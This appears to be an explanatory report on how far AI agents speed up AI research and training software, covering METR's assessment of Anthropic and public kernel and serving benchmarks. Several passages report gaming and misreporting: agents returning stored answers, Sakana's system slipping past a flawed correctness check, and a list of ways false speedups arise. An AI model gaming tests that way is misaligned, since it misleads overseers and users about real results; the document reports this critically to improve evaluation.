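Because the problem and the goal stay the same from one model to the next, the test shows clearly that Claude has become much better at this kind of work. But Mythos Preview differs from Opus 4 in many ways, and Anthropic doesn't link Mythos Preview's higher score to anything that earlier Claude models did for its training. Anthropic also calls the result "superhuman", although its human figure covers at most a day's work and it doesn't report how far a researcher would get in a week.

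### Why 52 times does not carry over

Anthropic itself warns against reading the result as a real-world training speedup, because the number depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Simple arithmetic suggests that it left a great deal. No processor can exceed 100% of its peak speed. If Mythos Preview made the same calculation 52 times as fast on the same hardware, the original code can have used at most 1/52, or 1.9%, of the processor's peak. (Some of the gain may instead come from doing less arithmetic or using a less precise number format.)

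Production runs start much closer to the hardware's limit. Reflection AI's Beam reached an MFU of 21%, so even perfect software could run the same calculation at most 4.8 times as fast. Chips usually achieve 80–85% of their peak in practice, which would make the speedup about fourfold. Much of the remaining loss comes from moving data between thousands of chips, which is mostly unnecessary for a small model.

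Changes to a small program are also quicker to test than changes to a large run. Even among small programs, the speedup depends heavily on the starting code. In OpenAI's NanoGPT test, GPT-5.6 Sol made the code it was given only 1.11 times as fast.

Anthropic describes Claude working on its production systems, though mostly on repairs. After a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the two to three days Anthropic would normally expect.

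In April 2026, Claude also made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in Anthropic's API, the service through which other companies' programs use Claude. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic presents the job as one that nobody would otherwise have done, so the estimate doesn't represent salary saved.

### Counting code

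Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic counts the lines that enter production and can be traced to Claude. The true share could be higher, because the tracing has gaps and ordinary programs generated some of the lines not traced to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

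The figure overstates Claude's share of the work. An engineer may spend a day deciding what to build and checking the result while Claude writes every line. The figure also counts a line of routine test code the same as a line in a critical kernel.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic gives the baseline as 2021–2025 in one place, which matters a little because output was flat through 2024 and began to climb in 2025. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

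If code output is eight times what it was in 2024 and Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times the whole output of 2024. Engineers who now mostly direct and review are unlikely to type more code than they used to, so part of that 20% is probably generated code or work by Claude that wasn't traced to it.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. One textbook formula shows how engineers producing eight times as much code could lead to a gain of about that size. It multiplies the amount of code by the amount of other work, each raised to the power of its share in research. If coding has a share of one half, eight times the code with the same amount of other work gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the output. With a share of one third, output exactly doubles.

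Kwa assumes that a line of code is as valuable and concise as one from before 2025. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion, and the assumption is doubtful. Many Anthropic employees thought that Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and only about as good by mid-2026. Some of the new code also does jobs, like the 800 fixes, that people had judged not worth their time. If the average line is less valuable, an eightfold rise in code could mean much less than a doubling of research.

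Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck as the amount of code has grown. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit the overall gain. A Claude-based reviewer now checks proposed changes first. In a test on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

### Work that Claude leads

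In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure in a post on the pace of AI development. It reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a piece of work when it does most of it under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and they might give too much credit to an agent that writes long, confident reports. The figure also doesn't measure Claude's share of the progress, because one good decision about a training run can contribute more than a hundred routine experiments.

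Staff interviewed by METR described a smaller role, saying that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Claude could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life". Both accounts can be true if Claude leads many small projects but few of those that determine how good the next model will be.

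Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is informative, but because the 129 moments were selected for the researcher's mistakes, the 64% mainly shows that Claude can often improve on a poor choice.

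### Why self-reported productivity is weak evidence

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research employees how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. By October, staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated around 12 times as much on average, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

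The 12 comes from informal polls on the company's Slack, in which people voted with emoji reactions. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR regarded the answers as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. Under Amdahl's law, if AI makes some tasks 12 times as fast and those tasks used to take 55% of the time needed for a result, the result arrives only twice as fast.

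METR had earlier evidence that people misjudge such gains. In its 2025 randomised trial, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown may not apply to today's agents, since the trial used tools from early 2025, but even experienced people can be wrong about whether they are working faster.

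In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that when it tried to repeat the measurement, 30% to 50% of the developers withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The study therefore missed the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR considered its new estimate a likely lower bound. Controlled trials become harder to run as people depend more on the tools, so companies have to rely on surveys.

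Those surveys also have faults. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected to a staff survey's sample size, wording and coarse answer choices. Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. It expects the true gain in March was somewhat below four, and notes that many respondents may not have thought carefully about their biases.

### What METR examined

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared on 5 November. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work from 12 August to 29 October. It held about 15 interviews and received benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, headcount, code, spending on agents and past gains in efficiency. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

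According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR didn't test the unreleased models itself or ask to. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that, by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR had previously thought a large acceleration unlikely, because research tends to yield diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on computing power.

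### How METR estimated the acceleration

The public part of the case rests on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research organisation, designed the original index to combine many benchmarks into one score per model. It assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, along with a number α for how steeply scores rise with capability. The expected score on a benchmark is then

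score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best match all the known results. This makes it possible to compare an old model with a new one even if they took mostly different tests. Todd, who couldn't get a clear explanation of how Anthropic's index differs from Epoch's, guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's probably gives more weight to programming and agent tasks.

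METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It dated unreleased models by the day most employees gained access. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The recent trend is about 29 points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of comments on the forum LessWrong. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15 points a year.

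The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. Brinsa reports that the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A ratio of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

The result is so sensitive because, under the formula, a rise from 95% to 98% on one benchmark implies the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 72%. Near the top of a test, a few questions can therefore greatly change a model's estimated capability, and some of those questions may have wrong answer keys. Anthropic's models now come close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks in the index.

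### Why the figure falls to 1.4

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case its progress before October 2025 was faster than it looked and 1.4 is more accurate. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks than Anthropic does. Their scores would then reflect real capability poorly, and including them would make Anthropic's acceleration look too small.

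The public data can't settle this. A test on problems no company had seen would help, because models tuned to the old benchmarks should lose more of their lead on new ones. Until someone runs such a test, the 1.4 figure is a good reason not to treat 1.9 as precise.

### A jump, a late start or a lasting change

METR's data include three recent models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR calls them Models 2, 3 and 4, and their training ended between July and October 2026. With these models included, the curve keeps rising faster than the old trend. This makes it less likely that Anthropic made a single large jump with Mythos Preview and then continued at its old pace, as one could argue from the public models alone.

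dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits well. If this is what happened, part of the 1.9 comes from a one-off jump, perhaps due to a larger model, and the lasting acceleration is smaller.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, proposes a different cause. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared. These learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before they answer. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025. Their acceleration was about as large and is visible in Epoch's public index too. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024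 were too weak.

This is a strong objection to any simple claim that Claude caused the break in the trend. METR partly agrees. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and it lists an unusually slow early period among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

METR nevertheless attributes most of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI. If Anthropic's pace has been roughly constant since late 2025, as nostalgebraist believes, the other causes must have faded as AI's contribution grew, which would be quite a coincidence. METR's attribution doesn't require that coincidence if the pace has kept rising. METR saw signs that some growth rates have increased again recently, but the public can't examine most of those signs.

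### Why faster growth in computing power is not the cause

Anthropic has used more and more computing power to train its models, and this surely made them better. But the earlier trend already includes the effect of steady growth in compute. If a company doubles its training compute every year and its models gain 15 points a year, another doubling should bring roughly another 15 points. To explain a rise to 29, compute would have to grow much faster than before.

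METR had access to Anthropic's records of training compute in many areas and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is one of METR's firmest conclusions, but outsiders can't check it because the underlying figures are confidential. Because it concerns only training compute, it doesn't by itself rule out a contribution from more compute for experiments or from more researchers. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the acceleration.

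### How much of it is due to AI

METR subjectively estimates that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the current acceleration, and describes the uncertainty as substantial. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about the share.

The 80% applies to the increase in Anthropic's pace of progress, not to all of its progress. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.67 times as fast. If the pace has risen only to 1.4, AI makes progress about 1.3 times as fast.

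The interviews suggest how AI might have this effect. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. More experiments lead to more progress only if some of the extra ones are useful and there are enough chips to run them. METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more and isn't confident in this finding.

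### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators, according to Brinsa. The factor of 2 matters because of a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains why METR thinks the company's July models may already have crossed that threshold.

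Anthropic gave lower figures in the system cards for its next models. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR got 1.9 because it added newer, unreleased models to the data.

Anthropic and METR disagree less than the headlines suggest. The speedup of "not yet 2" covers only the effect of AI help, while the doubling in the growth of benchmark scores includes all causes. If METR is right about both the doubling and the 80%, AI's own contribution is about 1.67, which is also below 2. The differences between 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 are small compared with METR's range of 1.3 to 3.

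### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and list the kinds of evidence removed, which include important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. METR writes that much of this material could be interpreted in several ways, and that readers now have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

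Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This argument is reasonable for a particular training method but weaker for a summary figure, such as the share of the speedup that comes from each stage of training. Such a figure would help outsiders judge the result without telling a competitor how to achieve it.

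Anthropic also cancelled part of the investigation midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. This part was meant to check how the company divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

METR saw historical data on how well Anthropic uses its chips and how efficiently it serves its models, the same kind of figures as Google's 1% and OpenAI's 20%. Because of the redactions, the public version doesn't show how much these figures improved or how much Claude contributed. The doubling could come largely from faster kernels and better scheduling, or almost entirely from better training data and more experiments.

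Some of this may become public, because McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish "in the coming weeks" its own analysis of how fast it is progressing.

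## Public experiments on training and serving code

In a growing number of public experiments, researchers have agents try to speed up training or serving software, and they publish the tasks, the test rules and sometimes the code. This makes the results easier for outsiders to check than METR's estimate for Anthropic, which is based mostly on evidence they can't check. Agents in these experiments now beat many standard implementations. The largest gains are for single kernels measured against simple baselines. In a test of whole production systems, the best agents typically reached about 1.3 times the original speed.

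### Kernels: from PyTorch to the hardware limit

KernelBench, which Meta's KernelEvolve passed in full, gave researchers a common way to compare models' kernels with PyTorch's. It is now mainly of historical interest, partly because beating PyTorch doesn't show how close a kernel is to the best possible one. The results also depended on how strictly researchers tested the kernels. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a stricter re-evaluation that cut the best model's speedup from 1.43 times to 0.88 times, which is slower than the reference.

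Nvidia's newer benchmark, SOL-ExecBench, adds a theoretical limit. For each of its 235 problems, Nvidia publishes the time of an optimised PyTorch version, b, and the time a perfect kernel would take on its B200 chip, p. A kernel that takes time t scores

score = (b − p) / ((t − p) + (b − p))

A kernel that only matches the PyTorch version scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. If b is 10 microseconds and p is 2, a kernel that takes 4 microseconds is 2.5 times as fast as the baseline and scores 0.8.

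Qu and colleagues at Amazon built an agent system that led three of the benchmark's public rankings on 11 November 2026. The benchmark's site timed the system's kernels on the 209 problems in those rankings, and they were on average 4.40 times as fast as Nvidia's baseline. Two were slower than the baseline, and 21 were less than 1.5 times as fast. Plain matrix multiplication was among the operations where the kernels were furthest from the hardware limit.

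The team also compared its kernels with the output of PyTorch's standard compiler on its own chips and measured an average speedup of 11.2. The site's figure for the same kernels was 4.47. The compiler's code takes about 2.11 times as long to run as Nvidia's baseline, and the team's chips ran at a higher clock speed, which accounts for another factor of about 1.19. Multiplying 4.47 by these two factors gives 11.2, so a team could truthfully report either figure for the same work.

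The system starts each problem from the PyTorch code and stores every correct kernel it finds in an archive. One agent reads the archive, picks a kernel and suggests how to improve it. Other agents each write and test a new version. All the agents use Claude Opus 5.5, which doesn't change during the search.

Keeping slower kernels let one search develop an idea it would have dropped if it had always continued from the fastest version. The best kernel so far on one path was 9.71 times as fast as the baseline when an agent rewrote its attention calculation for newer hardware features. The first rewrite reached only 1.52 times the baseline's speed. The next agent repaired it and reached 7.10, and another combined it with the best kernel found elsewhere in the search and reached 13.97. Descendants of the slow rewrite eventually reached 27.36.

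Over a thousand agents worked at once, but adding agents didn't by itself produce more experiments. At one point the GPUs were busy only about 13% of the time, although agents were queuing for all of them. Each test reserved a GPU for the whole job, including the time a CPU spent compiling the kernel. After the team moved compilation out of the reserved time and made several other changes, the system tested 3.6 times as many kernels per hour.

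A second experiment supports the same conclusion. When a language model chose what to try next, it beat a fixed search rule on 35 of 38 problems in the same amount of time, but it also made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. With equal numbers of attempts, it beat the rule on only 15. Qu and colleagues conclude that the rate of reliable measurements, not the number of agents, limits such a search, though they haven't tested this directly by varying the number of agents.

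### Where people still help

A public contest in 2026 showed more clearly what human help adds. According to *FastKernels* (2026), teams had 13 weeks to optimise five kernels from real language-model workloads. An agent had to produce the kernel from start to finish in one track, while people could work with the agent in the other. The contest built on *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026), a benchmark based on records of serving traffic, and on FlashInfer, an open-source library of fast serving kernels.

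Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, describe kernels that agents wrote without any hand-written CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming GPUs. The agents used about 1.9 billion tokens. The team measured speedups over PyTorch on its own B200, and the last column below divides the agents' result by FlashInfer's:

| Kernel | FlashInfer's speedup over PyTorch | Agents' speedup over PyTorch | Agents' speedup over FlashInfer |
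|---|---|---|---|
| Expert layers | 47 | 93 | 2.0 |
| Selecting tokens for sparse attention | 52 | 1,101 | 21 |
| Sparse attention | 10 | 181 | 18 |

The figure of 1,101 partly reflects the test cases. The operation picks the 2,048 most relevant tokens from a text. In 69 of the 128 cases, no text is longer than 2,048 tokens, so the kernel can keep every token and skip the calculation, which the PyTorch version still performs. The improvement is legitimate, but its value depends on how often a real service handles such short texts. For the expert layers, the contest's official test gave a speedup of 1.71 over FlashInfer, somewhat below the team's own result.

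Luo and colleagues did not edit or review the kernel code, but they intervened when the search stalled. The agents kept making small adjustments long after these had stopped helping. They sometimes undid a good change because an unrelated bug had appeared at the same time, and they missed important published examples. The team supplied references and pushed the agents towards bolder designs. The team also had to forbid shortcuts after some early versions achieved huge speedups by returning stored answers.

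*Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports that, in the same contest, fully autonomous agents still produced slower kernels than a matched workflow in which people chose references, interpreted measurements and decided which versions to keep.

Contest scores are hard to compare because published accounts differ on the baseline. *FastKernels* describes the baseline as FlashInfer's expert kernels. *AI-Assisted Gated DeltaNet Optimization on NVIDIA Blackwell* (2026) reports that the organisers measured speedup against a simple reference for the two kernels in its category. An entry in that category could therefore score well and still be slower than FlashInfer.

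Qu and colleagues gave agents optional reference documents, but the agents rarely opened them, and making the documents compulsory did not improve the kernels. In *Ask, Don't Equip*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that asking an agent short questions worked better than giving it many tools and documents. Their first agent worked autonomously and had many tools, retrieved documentation and processed measurements. After 133 steps, its kernel was stuck at half the speed of FlashAttention-3, a kernel written by experts. Their second agent had few special tools, but a person asked it questions, and its kernel reached 1.13 times FlashAttention-3's speed on the same tests.

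A typical question was whether the rival kernel finished its calculation sooner or only launched faster. To answer, the agent had to measure something it had been ignoring. Across the full project, people sent 162 messages while the agent made about 11,500 tool calls. The comparison both added a person and changed the agent's design, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the questions. But the result is consistent with the contest, where people also helped most by redirecting the search.

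### Whole training and serving systems

Tuning a complete training run is harder, because settings interact and each test occupies many chips. In November 2026, a team from Chinese companies and universities released a system that does this by searching over both launch settings, such as how to divide a model among chips, and code changes. The system must keep the model, data and amount of work per step the same.

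Two statistical models guide the search. The first estimates the factor by which each setting or code change multiplies the speed, with an extra term for pairs in which one change enables another. The second adds up how much memory each setting uses or saves. A run that crashes for lack of memory still shows a minimum amount that the combination needs. After other crashes, the system bans the smallest combination of settings that has never worked, but keeps trying each setting separately.

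This helped with a version of Google's open Gemma model on eight H200 GPUs. Training programs often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them in the backward pass. Turning this off saves time, but it left the run about 18 gigabytes short of memory. Compiling the model into more efficient code also failed, because it conflicted with a set of fused kernels. The system disabled those kernels, which removed the conflict and freed most of the missing memory. With a rewritten attention kernel as well, training became 2.75 times as fast. A system that tested each change alone would have rejected two of them.

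The developers report these results:

| Model and hardware | MFU before | MFU after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8 H100s | 25.3% | 43.8% | 1.73 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, 8 H200s | 6.4% | 17.6% | 2.75 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 8 H200s | 29.3% | 45.4% | 1.55 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 16 H100s | 8.7% | 13.2% | 1.51 |

The average MFU rose from 17.4% to 30.0%. The largest speedup came from the weakest baseline, and the developers don't show that experts had tuned any of the four baselines. Even after its improvement, the Gemma run used a smaller share of its chips' peak than Reflection AI's Beam did on 6,144 GPUs. The models differ too much for a precise comparison, but a baseline of 6.4% MFU clearly left room for easy gains.

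On the same four tasks, the developers also tried Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, a public program from 2026 in which an agent repeatedly changes and tests training code. Karpathy wrote it for nanochat, a small language model that trains on one GPU. Autoresearch averaged a speedup of 1.34, compared with 1.83 for the new system. On Gemma, it stopped improving at 1.29 and tried similar solutions in its remaining trials.

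A language model's predicted speedups correlated negatively with the measured ones. For Gemma, it predicted that compilation would save about 2%, but the measured gain was 55%. Measurements were also noisy on some shared machines, where repeated runs of the same code differed by over 6%, compared with less than 0.1% on dedicated machines. The system therefore retests its best candidates directly against the original before accepting them.

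The system also stores its findings for use on other clusters, along with the hardware, model and settings that produced them. These details matter because a change that helps on one chip can hurt on another. Splitting one model's matrices across two chips made training 24% faster on Nvidia's H20 but 4% slower on the H100, where calculation is faster and communication takes a larger share of the time.

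In a test on Qwen3.5-9B, a search that started with records from other types of chip reached a speedup of 1.82, while a search without records and one with all eligible records each reached 1.70. The gain may be real, since four searches under other test rules ended between 1.70 and 1.75, but it comes from one search on one task. Meta's store of old kernels similarly helps later searches.

In *ROOFLANG*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) avoid slow tests by simulating the hardware. Their agent rearranges a serving system's calculations and data, and the simulator estimates how each layout would perform. The agent found layouts for DeepSeek V4 Pro that, in simulation, raised both total throughput and the speed of individual answers by 6% to 50%. Simulation also lets the agent explore designs that existing software doesn't support. But the simulator assumes that communication overlaps perfectly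 with calculation and that work is spread evenly among experts, so a real system would probably gain less.

### RSIBench-Infra: twenty production tasks

The broadest public test so far is *RSIBench-Infra* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. It gave seven models, acting as agents, 16 serving tasks and four training tasks, and ran their work on real hardware. Each task used between one and 32 accelerators, either Nvidia H20s or Huawei Ascend chips. The models to be served ranged from a speech generator with 1.7 billion parameters to Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion.

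An agent starts with a working system based on the official instructions for that model and has eight hours to change any part of the software, from the serving program down to individual kernels. It submits its changes as a package, which the evaluator installs on clean machines. A separate program measures the speed, so the submitted code can't directly alter the timer. For Kimi K3, this program sends requests with the same lengths and repeated passages as real agent sessions, and counts how many tokens the system produces in an hour.

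Each submission must also pass a quality check. Most language models must answer questions about long texts. A speech recogniser must be able to transcribe generated speech with an average word error rate of at most 1.4%. In three of the training tasks, the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) must stay within 2% of the original at every update. A language model also reviews the changes for cheating.

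The benchmark counts a task as a success if the new system is more than 10% faster. Failed submissions count as zero in the median:

| Model | Tasks more than 10% faster | Median speedup | Average working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 16 of 20 | 1.33 | 3 h 36 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 of 10 | 1.34 | 3 h 25 min |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 of 20 | 1.28 | 5 h 26 min |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 20 | 1.28 | 6 h 29 min |
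| Qwen3.8-Max | 14 of 20 | 1.21 | 6 h 53 min |
| Kimi K3 | 12 of 20 | 1.13 | 5 h 9 min |
| Seed Evolving | 10 of 20 | 1.09 | 5 h 42 min |

Claude has only ten results because Anthropic's safety filter stopped the other tasks, so its row isn't directly comparable with the others. Each model tried each task once, and the models ran in different agent code, so small differences in the table mean little. The overall size of the speedups is more informative. A median speedup of about 1.3-fold is far below the 52-fold speedup in Anthropic's test on a small training program, and is probably closer to what an agent could achieve on a system that already works reasonably well.

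Wu and colleagues calculated each task's theoretical top speed on its hardware. The original versions reached between 2% and 70% of that speed, and the team doesn't claim they were well tuned. The largest gain the team highlights was Claude's 6.1-fold speedup of LLaDA2.1-mini, an unusual language model that fills in many tokens at once.

Of 23 submissions that added or adjusted speculative decoding, 22 were more than 10% faster, as were all 15 with specialised matrix kernels. Changes to how chips communicate succeeded in four of nine cases, and new training batch sizes in one of seven. Most successful submissions combined several changes, so these counts don't prove what caused each gain. The reviewers couldn't identify any optimisation in seven of the 86 successes, so some measured gains may come from differences between the agent's starting system and the recorded baseline.

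Most of the 44 unsuccessful attempts produced too little gain, and 19 contained no identifiable optimisation. Nine scored zero. Four of these did not start properly, four failed the quality gate, and reviewers rejected one for changing a setting that discourages repetition in speech. Qwen3.8-Max made one training task 25% faster but failed its quality gate.

Three of the four failed starts were on the same task, serving GLM-5.3-Flash on 16 Ascend chips. One of the three was by GLM-5.3, which had worked on Z.ai's own service for that model. In this test it had eight hours and no help from engineers. Its failure suggests that the extra time and human help mattered to Z.ai's result, though a single failure proves little about the model.

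### From the benchmark to everyday use

A faster kernel saves computing only if it is used. *FlashInfer-Bench* includes a function that inserts the fastest available kernels into the serving programs SGLang and vLLM. This makes adoption easier but doesn't show that the maintainers of those programs have accepted agents' code. Qu and colleagues have yet to test their kernels in a serving program, and they expect smaller gains there because such programs already use tuned libraries. A correction from Z.ai was merged into a public attention library, which is better evidence of practical value, though not of a speedup.

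## False speedups: the AI CUDA Engineer and later cases

Every speedup in a public experiment depends on the evaluator that checks and times the new code. In February 2025, a flawed evaluator led Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up, to announce kernels up to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. Within days, outsiders found that some of the kernels did not perform the required computation.

### Sakana's kernels

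*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) describes a system that turns PyTorch code into CUDA kernels. A language model first rewrites the code as a plain function, then translates it into a kernel that should give the same result. An evolutionary search, similar to AlphaEvolve's, then tries to make the kernel faster. In this search, several language models are shown up to five earlier kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest, and try to write a better one. An archive of finished kernels supplies examples for new tasks.

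The team tested the system on KernelBench's 250 tasks. In 186 of them, the new kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch's, with a median speedup of 1.52 times. Across all 250 tasks, the median was 1.34 times. Sakana's announcement emphasized the extremes, claiming speedups of 10 to 100 times, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). The paper names two operations with speedups of at least 50 times, a fused 3D convolution and multiplication by a diagonal matrix.

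Users on X soon tried the kernels, and one measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, traced the problem to a subtle error in Sakana's code, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a repost of a TechCrunch article. The article describes the claim as being about training, but the paper tested only the forward pass.

In a statement that appears in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana then admitted that a memory flaw in its evaluator had let some kernels avoid the correctness check, and that the system had also exploited weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised, tightened its tests and promised revised results.

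*KernelBench v0.1*, by KernelBench's developers at Stanford Scaling Intelligence, describes a flaw of this type. The evaluator runs the trusted version first, which leaves the correct answer in memory. A kernel that does nothing then gets the same memory for its output. The evaluator finds the correct answer there and passes the kernel, which took almost no time to run.

Seven months later, Sakana published *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with a newer version of the system. The paper reports an average speedup of 3.13x on 200 KernelBench tasks, which fell to 1.49x when the researchers excluded the more than 80 tasks with flaws.

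One of the flawed tasks ends with a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. Here the list contains a single number, so the softmax always gives 1. A kernel that was 124 times as fast as PyTorch's used 1 as the softmax's output. Its code still contained the long calculation before the softmax but ignored the result, and compilers normally remove unused calculations.

Another kernel multiplied by a diagonal matrix 51 times as fast as the PyTorch version. It did give the right answer, but the PyTorch version treated the diagonal matrix as a full one and spent nearly all its time multiplying by zeros, which a better-written line of PyTorch would have avoided. The February paper presented this operation as one of its best results.

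Some of the original gains were probably real, though modest. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), Hari, Balaji and colleagues at Nvidia had a language model review the fastest kernels in Sakana's archive for 59 tasks. It accepted a kernel for 52 of them, and the accepted kernels were on average 1.13 times as fast as PyTorch. The team used Sakana's own timings and did not rerun the kernels.

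### How a speed measurement goes wrong

Most false speedups come from one of five errors:

- The kernel reuses an old result. If a test repeats the same multiplication 100 times, a kernel can calculate it once and return the stored answer 99 times.
- The kernel skips work that the tested inputs don't need. If every test matrix contains only zeros, a kernel that always returns zeros will pass.
- The kernel uses lower precision. Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the data to move, and the rounding errors may be too small for the test to catch.
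- The clock misses part of the work. A program can hand a job to the GPU and carry on, so a timer that stops at the handover measures almost nothing.
- The baseline is slow. A kernel that is twice as fast as a simple version may still be slower than the library engineers actually use.

Stored results and lower precision can also be legitimate, since a real service may receive the same input repeatedly and many models run well on 8-bit numbers. Luo and colleagues let their agents use a cache if it would also work in a real service, but required separate timings with the cache empty and full.

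Poor timing methods can also hide real gains. Dozens of KernelBench's original tasks ran for only microseconds on an H100, so starting the kernel could take longer than the calculation. Suppose starting takes 10 microseconds and the calculation takes 3. A kernel that halves the calculation time reduces the total from 13 microseconds to 11.5, so it looks only 1.13 times as fast. Stanford Scaling Intelligence has since resized these tasks to run for 1 to 15 milliseconds.

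### Stronger models, more false results

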